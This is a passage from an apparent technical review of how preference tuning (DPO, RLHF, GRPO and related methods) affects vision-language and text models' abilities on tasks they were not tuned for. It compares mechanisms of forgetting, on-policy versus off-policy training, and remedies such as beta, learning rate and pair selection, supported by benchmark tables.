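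If easy pairs cause the damage, removing them should also help. Training without the easiest 10%, 25% and 50% of pairs gave SEED-Bench scores of 50.3, 51.1 and 52.2, all below the released weights' score. But if these runs used the study's usual β of 0.2, it is fairer to compare them with the team's own plain run at that setting, which scored 47.9. By that comparison, removing easy pairs helped slightly, though much less than reweighting them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that removing pairs also discards useful variety.

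The most direct test would be to train one model only on easy pairs and another only on hard ones, then compare their general scores. Qiu and colleagues trained a model on each of four difficulty groups but reported only hallucination tests. When they sorted the pairs with CLIP, training on easier pairs reduced hallucinated objects less. After training on the hardest quarter, 41.3% of descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 52.7% after training on the easiest. When they sorted by LLaVA's probabilities, the corresponding figures were 46.7% and 46.3%, so the pattern depends on how "easy" is defined.

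### A related problem with easy rejected answers

In *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues make a similar argument about rejected answers to which the model already gives very low probability. DPO's push on a pair shrinks as the loss falls, from 0.5β to 0.057β in the worked example. Zhang and colleagues argue that it often shrinks too little, and that the remaining push moves probability towards whichever answer is already most likely. They call this the "squeezing effect".

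Their method, CW-DPO, reduces the weight of the rejected answer as the model's average log-probability for its tokens falls. It also adds a special supervised stage beforehand, which discourages overconfidence. They applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, mainly on image captions:

| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| Plain DPO | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| CW-DPO | 74.6 | 89.6 |
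| CW-DPO with a constant weight | 73.6 | 88.3 |
| CW-DPO without the supervised stage | 71.8 | 86.3 |

Plain DPO caused no loss here, so the method had none to repair. The adaptive weight added only about a point on each test, and the supervised stage accounted for more of the gain. These results suggest that easy rejected answers can limit improvement, but do not show that such answers damage general ability.

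The theories about easy pairs and displacement seem to lead to opposite advice. Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with distinct answers, while Qiu and colleagues give more weight to pairs whose answers are hard to tell apart. These recommendations conflict only partly, because each group measures similarity differently. VaPR's pairs are nearly identical in length and wording, yet models tuned on them generally kept their visual scores.

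Pairs of medium difficulty may work best. Among the four groups sorted by LLaVA's probabilities, the second-hardest gave the lowest rate of hallucinated objects. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the hardest group contains errors, such as rejected answers that are correct. In *S2H-DPO*, Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026) write plausible rejected answers for questions about several images, but discard the quarter of pairs whose answers are most alike. They report that their models kept their single-image ability, measured on MMStar and POPE. They changed the tasks as well as the pairs, so the result does not isolate the effect of difficulty.

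### Learning from the wording while ignoring the image

A model can sometimes tell the chosen answer from the rejected one without the image. If rejected answers tend to be longer or vaguer, for example, it can reach a low DPO loss just by learning to avoid that style. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *mDPO* by removing every image from the preference data. They tuned Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 pairs from the dataset used for Silkie. Training without images gave about the same MMHal-Bench score as training with them, or a slightly better one.

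The images therefore seem to have added little to what the model learned from DPO. Its MMHal-Bench score still rose from 2.11 to 2.28 after ordinary DPO, so this does not mean that DPO made it worse at using images. The benchmark's 96 questions may also be too few to detect a moderate difference between the two versions.

Wang and colleagues made two changes to the loss. The first compares two images instead of two answers, like the extra loss in ContraSafe-VL. It trains the model to give the same answer a higher log-ratio with the original image than with a cropped version that lacks much of the relevant detail.

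The second change is an anchor, a term that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer:

anchor loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ) )

In the earlier worked example, the chosen answer's log-ratio fell to −10. The anchor loss would rise from 0.693 to 1.313, cancelling nearly all of the fall in the DPO loss. This makes displacement much less rewarding, and testing the two changes separately allows a comparison between displacement and neglect of the image:

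| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, % of descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO with anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO with image pairs | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| DPO with both (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0 |

The image pairs helped more than the anchor, so ignoring the image appears to have been the larger problem for this model. Together, the two changes helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Cropped images worked better than unrelated ones, which the model could reject too easily. After training with unrelated images, 40.7% of descriptions still mentioned an object that was not in the picture.

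Much of mDPO's improvement over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from questions with a false premise, such as questions about an object that is not in the image. The score on these questions was 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. However, the share of real objects that Bunny mentioned on AMBER fell from 75.6% before tuning to 67.4% after mDPO, compared with 74.1% after DPO. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not show this fall. Bunny may have become more cautious as well as more accurate.

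All three benchmarks measure hallucination, so the results provide little evidence about tasks the models were not tuned for. If DPO trained models to ignore images in general, scores should fall on chart reading and visual question answering but not on text-only tasks. Wang and colleagues did not measure either kind of task.

Models may also neglect images before any preference tuning. Wu, Sun and colleagues suggest in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* that earlier training never explicitly teaches models to match their words to fine visual details. If so, DPO may simply fail to correct an existing weakness.

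*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) describes "visual forgetting" in models trained to reason, where attention to the image weakens as the answer gets longer. It attributes this to text-heavy training data and to predicting each word from the words before it. Preference tuning that lengthens answers might have the same effect, but this would not explain a drop in accuracy on questions that the model still answers in one word.

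### Drift in shared weights

The last explanation requires no particular fault in DPO and applies to RLHF as well. Any update to the language model changes its answers to other prompts, and preference data can correct an unwanted change only on prompts like those it contains. Zhang and colleagues give an approximation for one small training step. If the model trains on example u, the average log-probability per token of an answer to another question, o, changes by about

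−η · ⟨ A, K(o, u) · G ⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and G describes how the loss on u depends on the model's raw scores for the next token. K measures how much the two examples depend on the same weights, and A describes how sensitive the answer to o is to its own token scores. When K is close to zero, training on u barely affects o. This may have happened in Janus-Pro, whose gradients for image questions and image generation were nearly perpendicular. DPO on questions alone left its image generation about the same.

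The formula predicts that other answers will change, but not whether they will get better or worse. It can therefore also account for gains, such as the better text conversation that Li and colleagues found after DPO on image questions. But this makes the drift explanation hard to refute, because it is compatible with almost any pattern of scores.

Zhang and colleagues measured drift by tuning a model on 10,000 simple caption examples and comparing its predictions on 1,000 others before and after. The total variation distance, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, was about 0.45 after plain DPO and 0.15 after CW-DPO. Plain DPO often gave the most likely token a probability above 80%, while CW-DPO kept it at 50 to 60%. The CW-DPO model drifted less and also wrote better captions, with a CIDEr score (which measures similarity to human captions)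 of 142.6, against 137.2 for plain DPO.

This links drift to quality only on captions, the task the model was being trained on. In the study's main comparison, plain DPO left the MMBench score level and raised the MMMU score slightly. A model's predictions can apparently change a lot on one task without its performance falling on others.

Supervised training shows the role of shared weights most clearly. *Projector Is All You Train* (2026) adds 3D scans to the inputs that language models can process. Training only the connector cannot change the model's text skills, because the language model's weights stay the same. When the developers also trained the language model, language scores fell overall, especially for a Llama model. Vision scores generally rose in the Qwen models, although the paper warns that this gain is misleading.

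Drift also affects some skills much more than others. *CapTrack* (2026) compares text models after DPO and after instruction tuning. Performance across languages fell by about 9% in one DPO case and by up to 29.4% after instruction tuning, while understanding of supplied text hardly changed. Behavior shifted most in style and level of detail. This pattern fits drift, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the training examples had a different style.

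If off-target skills decline because the tuning data does not cover them, adding data that does should help. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that mixing general data into the training of vision-language models for reasoning preserved their general knowledge, but it tested RLVR and SFT, not preference tuning. The closest test with RLHF is InstructGPT, where adding pretraining updates restored much of the lost performance on text tasks. Added data can also improve scores by restoring an answer format, so a recovery does not prove that drift had damaged the underlying skill.

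### Which losses could be temporary

Displacement, easy pairs and neglect of the image would mainly change which answers the model favors. Developers usually freeze the image encoder during preference tuning, so the language model still receives the same visual information. If one of these mechanisms lowered performance, a clearer prompt or brief retraining on correct answers should recover much of the loss. Huang and colleagues make a stronger claim about displacement, that the model forgets its confidence in correct visual features, but a lower POPE score would fit either description.

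Drift is the mechanism most likely to cause a lasting loss of capability, because training can overwrite weights that a skill depends on. But Zhu and colleagues' supervised experiments, in which performance partly recovered, suggest that drift can also cause a temporary drop in performance.

The DPO experiments cannot settle which drops in ability are temporary, because the researchers changed the loss function or the data and trained a new version of the model. A better result shows that the drop was avoidable, but recovering the ability in the damaged model would show that it was still there. For multimodal preference tuning, the evidence for drift as a cause of these drops is less direct. The experiments that froze weights or added general data used text models or other kinds of training, and Zhang and colleagues' caption experiment shows only a correlation between less drift and better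 captions.

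## Does learning from the model's own answers preserve more?

If drift in shared weights causes some of the losses on tasks a model was not tuned for, training that changes those weights less should cause smaller losses. Training on answers the model already tends to give may limit the change. Experiments that reward the model for correct answers support this idea fairly well, though their results differ on how much forgetting remains. Few experiments have tested it with preference tuning, and their results are mixed.

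### On-policy and off-policy preference tuning

An answer is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it, and off-policy otherwise. Ordinary DPO is usually off-policy, because people or other models wrote at least one answer in each pair. Even when the starting model wrote both answers, they become off-policy as the model changes during training.

RLHF and online DPO are on-policy because they sample new answers from the model being trained throughout training. RLHF's preference data may include answers from other models, but only the reward model is trained directly on those answers.

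An invented example shows why the source of the answers could matter. A model gives one of three answers to a question: A, which is wrong, with 60% probability; B, which is right, with 30%; and C, which is right but oddly worded, with 10%. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness could remove A and raise B and C in proportion, to 75% and 25%. The KL divergence from the original model would be log(1/0.4), or 0.92. Supervised training on a teacher who always writes C would raise C to 100%, and the divergence would be log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both trained models would always be right, but the second would be much further from the original.

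Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved in *RL's Razor* that the proportional change is the smallest change, measured by this divergence, that makes every answer correct. They also proved that, under some conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct model closest to its starting point.

### Offline, online and mixed DPO

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of data on LLaVA-1.6-7B, now an old model. Offline DPO used stored pairs from POVID, where GPT-4V had inserted errors into answers, or from RLHF-V, where people had corrected errors in answers. Online DPO used the same prompts, but LLaVA-1.6-7B wrote the answers during training and LLaVA-1.6-34B judged them. Mixed DPO used either a stored pair or a new one, chosen at random with equal probability.

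The first two tests in the table measure hallucination. The grader for this version of MMHal-Bench received the image as well as the answer.

| Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | TextVQA | GQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 | 43.9 |
| POVID, offline | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 64.6 | 64.1 | 40.6 |
| POVID, online | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 43.3 |
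| POVID, mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 64.9 | 64.5 | 42.8 |
| RLHF-V, offline | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 64.8 | 62.9 | 37.2 |
| RLHF-V, online | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 64.9 | 64.1 | 41.0 |
| RLHF-V, mixed | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 41.1 |

The RLHF-V runs fit the hypothesis best. Offline and online DPO reached the same MMHal-Bench score, but the offline model lost 1.3 points on GQA and the online one only 0.2. With POVID, neither method changed GQA or TextVQA by more than 0.3 points, so there was no clear loss to prevent. Online DPO also improved POPE much less in the POVID runs, so it may have preserved more only because it changed the model less.

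Online and offline DPO differed in the judge as well as the answers. When LLaVA-1.6-7B judged its own answers to the POVID prompts, online DPO scored 40.7 on MM-Vet, almost the same as offline DPO. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so chance could explain most of the differences. Amirloo and colleagues also searched over training settings and reported the best result for each method, so their results may understate the typical loss.

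Another of their experiments changed fewer things at once. The chosen answers came from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data, and the model wrote the rejected ones with nearly all of the image hidden. In the offline version the starting model wrote all the rejected answers in advance, and in the online version the current model wrote them during training. Writing them during training gave no advantage on general tests. The offline version scored 64.0 on GQA and 43.4 on MM-Vet, and the online version scored 63.7 and 43.1. But only the rejected answers were on-policy, so the experiment doesn't test whether on-policy chosen answers would preserve more.

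Stored answers also vary in how closely they resemble the model's own. Amirloo and colleagues tuned a model on 5,000 pairs, taking the chosen answers either from GPT-4V or from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older relative of that model. The LLaVA answers gave better results on all four general tests, including 64.2 against 64.0 on GQA. This fits the hypothesis, but the differences are small.

In the same study, RLHF preserved no more capability than offline DPO. After PPO with a reward model trained on VLFeedback and the POVID prompts, the model scored 64.0 on GQA, 63.9 on TextVQA and 40.5 on MM-Vet. In the SPA-VL safety experiments, however, PPO usually preserved more than DPO. Learning rates may explain part of this difference, since PPO's rate was half of DPO's in SPA-VL but nearly three times the highest DPO rate in the first study.

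A poor reward model can also undo any benefit of training a model on its own answers. When Amirloo and colleagues used a reward model trained on POVID, the answers of the model they were tuning collapsed during reinforcement learning.

### Bringing corrected answers closer to the model

If the model hallucinates the same object in every answer, preference pairs sampled from it won't contain the correction. A person or a stronger model can supply one, but that makes the chosen answer off-policy.

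*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO barely learns such corrections. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a 50-token corrected answer from −150 to −100. At a β of 0.1, the answer's reward is now 5. If the rejected answer's log-probability has not changed, the weight on the pair's gradient has fallen from 0.5β to about 0.007β. Yet the corrected answer still averages −2 per token, so the model would almost never write it.

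They go further and claim that DPO can never learn a chosen answer with almost no probability under the reference model, because the KL divergence would become infinite. The divergence is infinite only if the probability is exactly zero, which a language model does not normally assign to any text. For a merely unlikely answer, it is large but finite.

OPA-DPO adds a supervised stage before DPO. GPT-4V makes small corrections to the model's answers, and the model trains on the corrected answers and on reference answers. The resulting model becomes the reference model for DPO. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on 4,800 samples. The POPE scores are accuracy on the benchmark's hardest part.

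| Training | AMBER, descriptions with hallucination (%) | Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object (%) | AMBER, real objects mentioned (%) | POPE | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 51.6 | 84.9 | 83.0 |
| DPO without the supervised stage | 22.6 | 23.0 | 48.0 | – | – |
| Supervised stage only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 52.8 | 82.5 | – |
| OPA-DPO | 11.6 | 13.0 | 47.9 | 82.6 | 83.2 |

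The two stages together reduced hallucination far more than either did alone. But the supervised stage used a learning rate 20 times that of the DPO stage, so the full method also trained the model much harder than DPO alone.

The only test of general ability was LLaVA-Bench, apparently in its 90-question version, which is small enough that the results are weak evidence. The score stayed level for this model and rose from 82.9 to 85.5 for the 13B version. POPE accuracy fell by 2.3 points on 3,000 questions, more than chance would normally produce, although Yang and colleagues describe it as unchanged. They found that the model answers "yes" less often and leaves out more uncertain details.

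OPA-DPO moves the model towards the data, so it does not test whether moving a model less preserves more. On 200 heavily corrected answers, the average KL divergence per token from the original model was 0.039 after plain DPO, 0.276 after OPA-DPO's supervised stage alone, and 0.371 after all of OPA-DPO.

RLAIF-V comes closer to testing this because it takes both answers from the starting model. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it cut the hallucination rate on AMBER to 16.2% but lowered POPE accuracy to 81.6%. POVID, an off-policy method, kept POPE accuracy at 84.8% but barely reduced hallucination, to 34.3%. It may have preserved more accuracy because it reduced hallucination so little.

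### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

The broader evidence mostly comes from models that learn new tasks with checkable answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter text model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with SFT and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier performance on other tasks, while the SFT models lost much more.

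To find the cause, they tested four methods on the science questions. Two were on-policy: GRPO and a simpler method that learned only from the model's correct answers. The other two were off-policy: SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares right and wrong answers. The simpler on-policy method preserved about as much as GRPO, and SimPO preserved about as little as SFT. Whether the answers come from the model itself therefore seems to matter more than whether training also makes wrong answers less likely.

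This experiment is the most relevant of these to preference tuning because it uses SimPO. But SimPO has no reference model, so the result may overstate how much a model would forget under DPO.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, ran a similar comparison on images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven visual tasks in turn, rewarding correct answers and the required format. By the end, scores on the seven tasks had fallen from their peaks by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. They also ran three general tests, one of them text-only, with two other reinforcement learning methods, RLOO and ReMax:

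| Test and prompt | Before | SFT | GRPO | RLOO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, reason first | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 48.7 |
| MMMU, answer directly | 48.7 | 39.9 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (text), reason first | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 35.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (text), answer directly | 40.0 | 30.1 | 42.2 | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| POPE, reason first | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 85.2 |
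| POPE, answer directly | 82.2 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 87.2 |

GRPO improved every score. ReMax lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 12 points with a reasoning prompt but raised it by a point with a direct-answer prompt, so the model had apparently kept the knowledge. SFT lowered the score by about 10 to 17 points with either prompt. With the reasoning prompt, the loss was almost as large when the model trained on all seven tasks at once, so the order of tasks was not the main cause.

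The comparison favors reinforcement learning because SFT used a learning rate ten times as high and, on some tasks, learned more. On questions about medical images, the SFT model's score rose from 21.8% to 62.2%, while the GRPO model's rose only to 41.3%. Some of the extra forgetting may be a result of that extra learning. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models at equal accuracy on the new task.

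*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. According to Lai and colleagues, it also found that SFT causes less forgetting when the training answers include reasoning.

### Forgetting on newer tasks

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier tests were too easy. The datasets in Lai and colleagues' study came out two to seven years before the model, so it may have been pretrained on similar material. The jigsaw study used only one new task. Luo and colleagues therefore chose five datasets from 2025, covering medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The correct answers in these datasets were generally less predictable to an untuned Qwen3-VL-4B than those in the older ones.

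They then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on the five tasks in turn. Dr. GRPO and GSPO are variants of GRPO.

| Training | Average just after each task | Average at the end | Average of 11 general scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 59.5 |
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | – |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.3 | 44.7 | 51.8 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |

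Every method caused forgetting. GSPO was the best of these methods for learning the new tasks, but by the end scores had dropped 14 points on those tasks and 8.6 points on the general tests. Reinforcement learning still caused smaller losses than SFT, which lowered scores by 22 and 15 points respectively. The results contradict the claim that reinforcement learning causes hardly any forgetting, but not the claim that it causes less than SFT.

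Answer format may account for some of the general losses. The untuned model scored only 65.0 on DocVQA, where MiMo-VL scored 95. The training rewards also penalized answers of fewer than 20 words, which could lower scores on tests that expect short answers. The effects also varied by skill. With GRPO, the MathVista score rose from 56.9 to 65.1, while the RealWorldQA score fell from 68.2 to 47.6.

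*Taming the Implicit* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that models trained with reinforcement learning forget much more when successive tasks are very different. Preference tuning for one narrow purpose could differ this much from a model's earlier training, although neither study tested it.

### Counting answers that turn from right to wrong

Harmon and colleagues took a wider view, comparing nearly 30 text models with the checkpoints they started from. To correct for lucky guesses, they subtract a term from the share of answers that turn from right to wrong. For scores a before training and b after it, on questions with k options, the term is

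(1 − a) · (1 − b)/(k − 1)

If a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the correction for guessing is 0.2 × 0.3/3, or 2%. Suppose 14% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Subtracting 2 percentage points from each leaves 12% forgotten and 2% newly correct.

In Harmon and colleagues' analysis of reasoning training, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and highest for questions about culture and factual knowledge. They did not separate reinforcement learning from SFT because the two behaved alike. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, trained with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, forgot more than the others in its group, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random multilingual text. Intellect-2, another reinforcement learning model, forgot very little but had also learned very little.

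These were finished models from many developers, with different data and amounts of training, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of on-policy answers. It does show that the advantage of such answers is not large enough to stand out from those other differences.

### From checked answers to preferences

Nearly all the evidence for less forgetting comes from RLVR or similar training. It is relevant to RLHF and online DPO only because they also train on the model's own answers, and part of the advantage may come from the reward rather than from those answers.

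Lai and colleagues credit their result to selective updates. If GRPO samples eight answers to a question and all are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Questions that are already solved or far too hard therefore cause little change. But a learned reward model almost never gives eight answers the same score, and because GRPO divides the differences between scores by their spread, even trivial differences could produce a full-sized update.

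The proof in *RL's Razor* also depends on a right-or-wrong reward. In the invented example, training could stop once the model gave only B and C, because both were right. A learned reward might score C slightly higher, perhaps for its length. Without a KL penalty, the highest-scoring policy would then be to answer C every time, with a divergence of 2.30, the same as the supervised model's.

InstructGPT shows that on-policy preference training can make a model much worse at tasks it wasn't tuned for. After RLHF, the model scored 14 points below the SFT model on few-shot SQuADv2, despite a KL penalty. In Voxtral Small, online DPO slightly increased transcription errors, while ordinary DPO left them about the same.

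### What KL divergence explains

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended closely on how far training had moved a model's answers to the new task, measured by KL divergence, regardless of the training method. In a small image classifier, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights accounted for 34 to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

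When they also gave the classifier supervised labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, it forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. On-policy training therefore seems to help by keeping the divergence low, and well-chosen off-policy answers could do the same. Amirloo and colleagues observed something related in RLHF, where models with a higher β and less divergence did better on benchmarks than models with higher rewards.

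A low measured divergence is different from a KL penalty, which Shenfeld and colleagues did not use. When Lai and colleagues removed theirs, average accuracy on the seven tasks fell only from 60.0% to 59.5%, but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. The POPE score fell to 74.2 when the prompt asked for reasoning, but not when it asked for a direct answer. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the penalty reduced forgetting in the 4B model but did not help consistently across model sizes.

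Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty measures the wrong thing, because it uses prompts from the current task while forgetting happens on earlier ones. They prove a limit on the loss that uses the earlier task instead:

loss on the earlier task ≤ B · √( H · D/2 )

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the earlier task's prompts. If rewards range from 0 to 1, answers have at most 100 tokens, and D is 0.001, the limit is 0.22. Even this small divergence allows a loss of up to 22 points, though the actual loss could be zero.

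The two findings are compatible. Divergence on the new task can show which of several ways of learning that task will cause the least forgetting, but not how much different tasks interfere with one another. It also does not distinguish a lost skill from a new answer format, or a loss from a gain. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why larger shifts on a new task disrupt earlier abilities.

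## What preserves off-target ability, and at what cost?

Gentler training settings, fewer updates, better-chosen preference pairs and averaging with the starting model have all reduced the loss of ability on other tasks. Most of the controlled evidence comes from text models. These remedies usually reduce the gain from preference tuning too. The main exception comes from one text study, where a method of choosing pairs preserved more ability and matched the preference gain from the full dataset.

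### Beta and the learning rate

Xu and colleagues tested a wide range of settings for the DPO stage of Apertus 1.5. In one series, they tuned the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.0, a text-only model, with a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, which makes β look unusually large. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a β of 25 works like 0.25 in ordinary DPO. All the runs below used the same learning rate and batch size.

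| β | AlpacaEval, conversation | BBH, reasoning | HumanEval, code | ToxiGen, spotting toxic statements | Average of 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 5.1 | 54.1 | 65.0 | 78.5 | 47.8 |
| 5 | 44.1 | 32.5 | 59.6 | 72.5 | 50.4 |
| 25 | 26.1 | 55.5 | 69.1 | 74.2 | 52.9 |
| 50 | 16.6 | 55.9 | 70.7 | 78.8 | 51.7 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 55.5 | 68.9 | 78.4 | 50.4 |

At a β of 5, the model gained the most in conversation but lost 22 points on BBH. Some of that loss may come from formatting, because BBH answers have to match exactly. Raising β to 25 removed the loss but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 18 points. Higher values protected the ToxiGen score but otherwise mostly reduced the conversation gain further. The runs at 5 and 100 have the same average score, so choosing β by the average alone would miss that the first did much worse at reasoning and the second barely improved at conversation.

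The learning rate involves a similar trade-off. In another series of experiments, Xu and colleagues applied DPO to an unfinished version of Apertus 1.5 8B, first with stored pairs of answers and then with pairs the model had written itself.

| Training | AlpacaEval | DROP, reasoning over a passage | HumanEval | Average of 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 9.4 | 47.4 | 79.3 | 51.7 |
| DPO with stored pairs | 27.2 | 47.0 | 80.0 | 55.4 |
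| then own answers, rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 26.2 | 46.7 | 79.1 | 55.7 |
| then own answers, rate 10⁻⁶ | 36.4 | 45.8 | 79.1 | 56.4 |
| then own answers, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 41.0 | 35.9 | 73.2 | 57.1 |

The middle rate achieved two thirds of the extra AlpacaEval gain and lost about a point on DROP, while the highest rate lost 11 points. Xu and colleagues still preferred the highest rate, which had the best average. Because of a coding error, the answers in these runs came from the model at the start of the second stage, so the table does not test fully on-policy training.

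Training settings that suit one model can harm a larger one. On the text-only Apertus 1.0 70B, the learning rate chosen for the 8B model, with a β of 0.1, lowered the average coding score from 60.5 to 44.3 and the mathematics score from 27.2 to 20.7. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.25, those scores were 60.0 and 28.7, but the conversation score rose by 4.3 points instead of 9.3, and agreement with the project's published principles rose by 10 points instead of 29. The first run also shortened replies from 280 tokens to 160, so some of its losses may come from shorter answers.

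None of these sweeps includes an image or audio test. Only the learning-rate series on Apertus 1.5 8B started from a multimodal checkpoint, but its preference data and tests were text.

There is less evidence from vision-language models. In the experiments described earlier, a lower learning rate protected the VaPR models, but a higher β did not restore SEED-Bench scores when Qiu and colleagues trained on the BPO pairs. Raising β therefore may not fix a poor match between the data and the model.

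### Fewer updates and LoRA

With a larger batch, the model makes fewer updates in each pass through the data. Xu and colleagues varied the batch size in ordinary DPO on Apertus 1.0 8B, with β at 0.1 and the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁷:

| Batch size | AlpacaEval | DROP | ToxiGen | Average of 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 5.1 | 42.7 | 78.5 | 47.8 |
| 512 | 32.5 | 45.4 | 66.5 | 51.8 |
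| 256 | 33.6 | 44.1 | 59.2 | 51.6 |
| 128 | 32.2 | 42.2 | 57.0 | 51.5 |

They concluded that batch size matters little, which is true on average. But runs with a batch size of 512 made a quarter as many updates per pass as those with 128. They gained just as much in conversation and lost 12 points on ToxiGen instead of 21.5. This suggests that the later updates in a long run can reduce off-target ability without improving the target task. It is not a clean test of stopping early, because a larger batch also makes each update less noisy.

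LoRA instead limits the directions in which the weights can change, but not how far they can change. It represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

LoRA alone did not prevent losses in Yuan's text model. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, kept its general scores after LoRA training on the VaPR pairs but not after LoRA training on the BPO pairs. Neither study compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same model and pairs, so the results do not show whether LoRA reduced the losses.

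### Adding an SFT term or general data

Developers can also add a term to the loss that rewards the model for making the chosen answer more probable:

loss = DPO loss − λ · log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺|

Here |y⁺| is the number of tokens in the chosen answer and λ is the weight of the new SFT term. In the earlier example of displacement, the log-probability of a 20-token chosen answer fell from −40 to −50 while the DPO loss fell from 0.693 to 0.059. With λ at 1, the SFT term rises from 2.0 to 2.5, so the total loss falls only from 2.693 to 2.559. If training instead leaves the chosen answer at −40 and lowers the rejected one to −70, the DPO loss is again 0.059 but the total is 2.059, so the SFT term makes training favor this outcome over displacement.

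InternVL's mixed preference optimization (MPO) combines a DPO loss, a term that scores each answer separately, and an SFT term. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) compares MPO with SFT on the same chosen answers, using InternVL2-8B for both. MPO did better on every benchmark. On M3CoT, a test of reasoning about images, it scored 79.2 against 67.8 for SFT.

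That comparison supports the preference part of the loss. Finding out what the SFT term protects would require comparing MPO with and without that term. One reason for caution is that the SFT model scored lower on MM-Vet and POPE when it reasoned first than when it answered directly. If the chosen answers come from other models, an SFT term also trains the model on off-policy text, and SFT on such answers lowered general scores in several of the earlier experiments.

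Mixing in general data avoids that problem by applying the extra term to other tasks. InstructGPT's objective, with the mix, was roughly to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

where z is ordinary pretraining text and γ sets its weight. This restored few-shot SQuADv2 where a much higher β had not. The closest multimodal test is the VLGuard experiment, in which 5,000 ordinary examples brought back most of the helpfulness that safety training had removed. But that was SFT, and the visual scores had not fallen in the first place. For RLHF or DPO on a multimodal model, the benefit of general data is plausible but lacks a controlled test.

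### Choosing which pairs to train on

The preference pairs themselves offer more room for improvement than the settings do, at least in text. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* proposes BALIGN, which gives every pair a risk score and trains only on the 5% with the lowest scores. The score has three parts:

1. The reference margin is the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, both under the reference model. A margin far from zero in either direction counts as risky.
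2. The length difference is the gap in tokens between the two answers.
3. The similarity compares the words of the prompt and chosen answer with those of general test questions. High similarity counts as risky.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a positive margin counts three times as much as a negative one. If the chosen answer averages −1.2 per token and the rejected one −1.8, the margin is 0.6 and the risk is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. Swapping the two values gives a risk of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. BALIGN then scales each part to between 0 and 1 and adds them.

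To check each of the three parts, the study sorted Anthropic's human preference data by that part, split the data into fifths, and trained a separate Llama model on each fifth.
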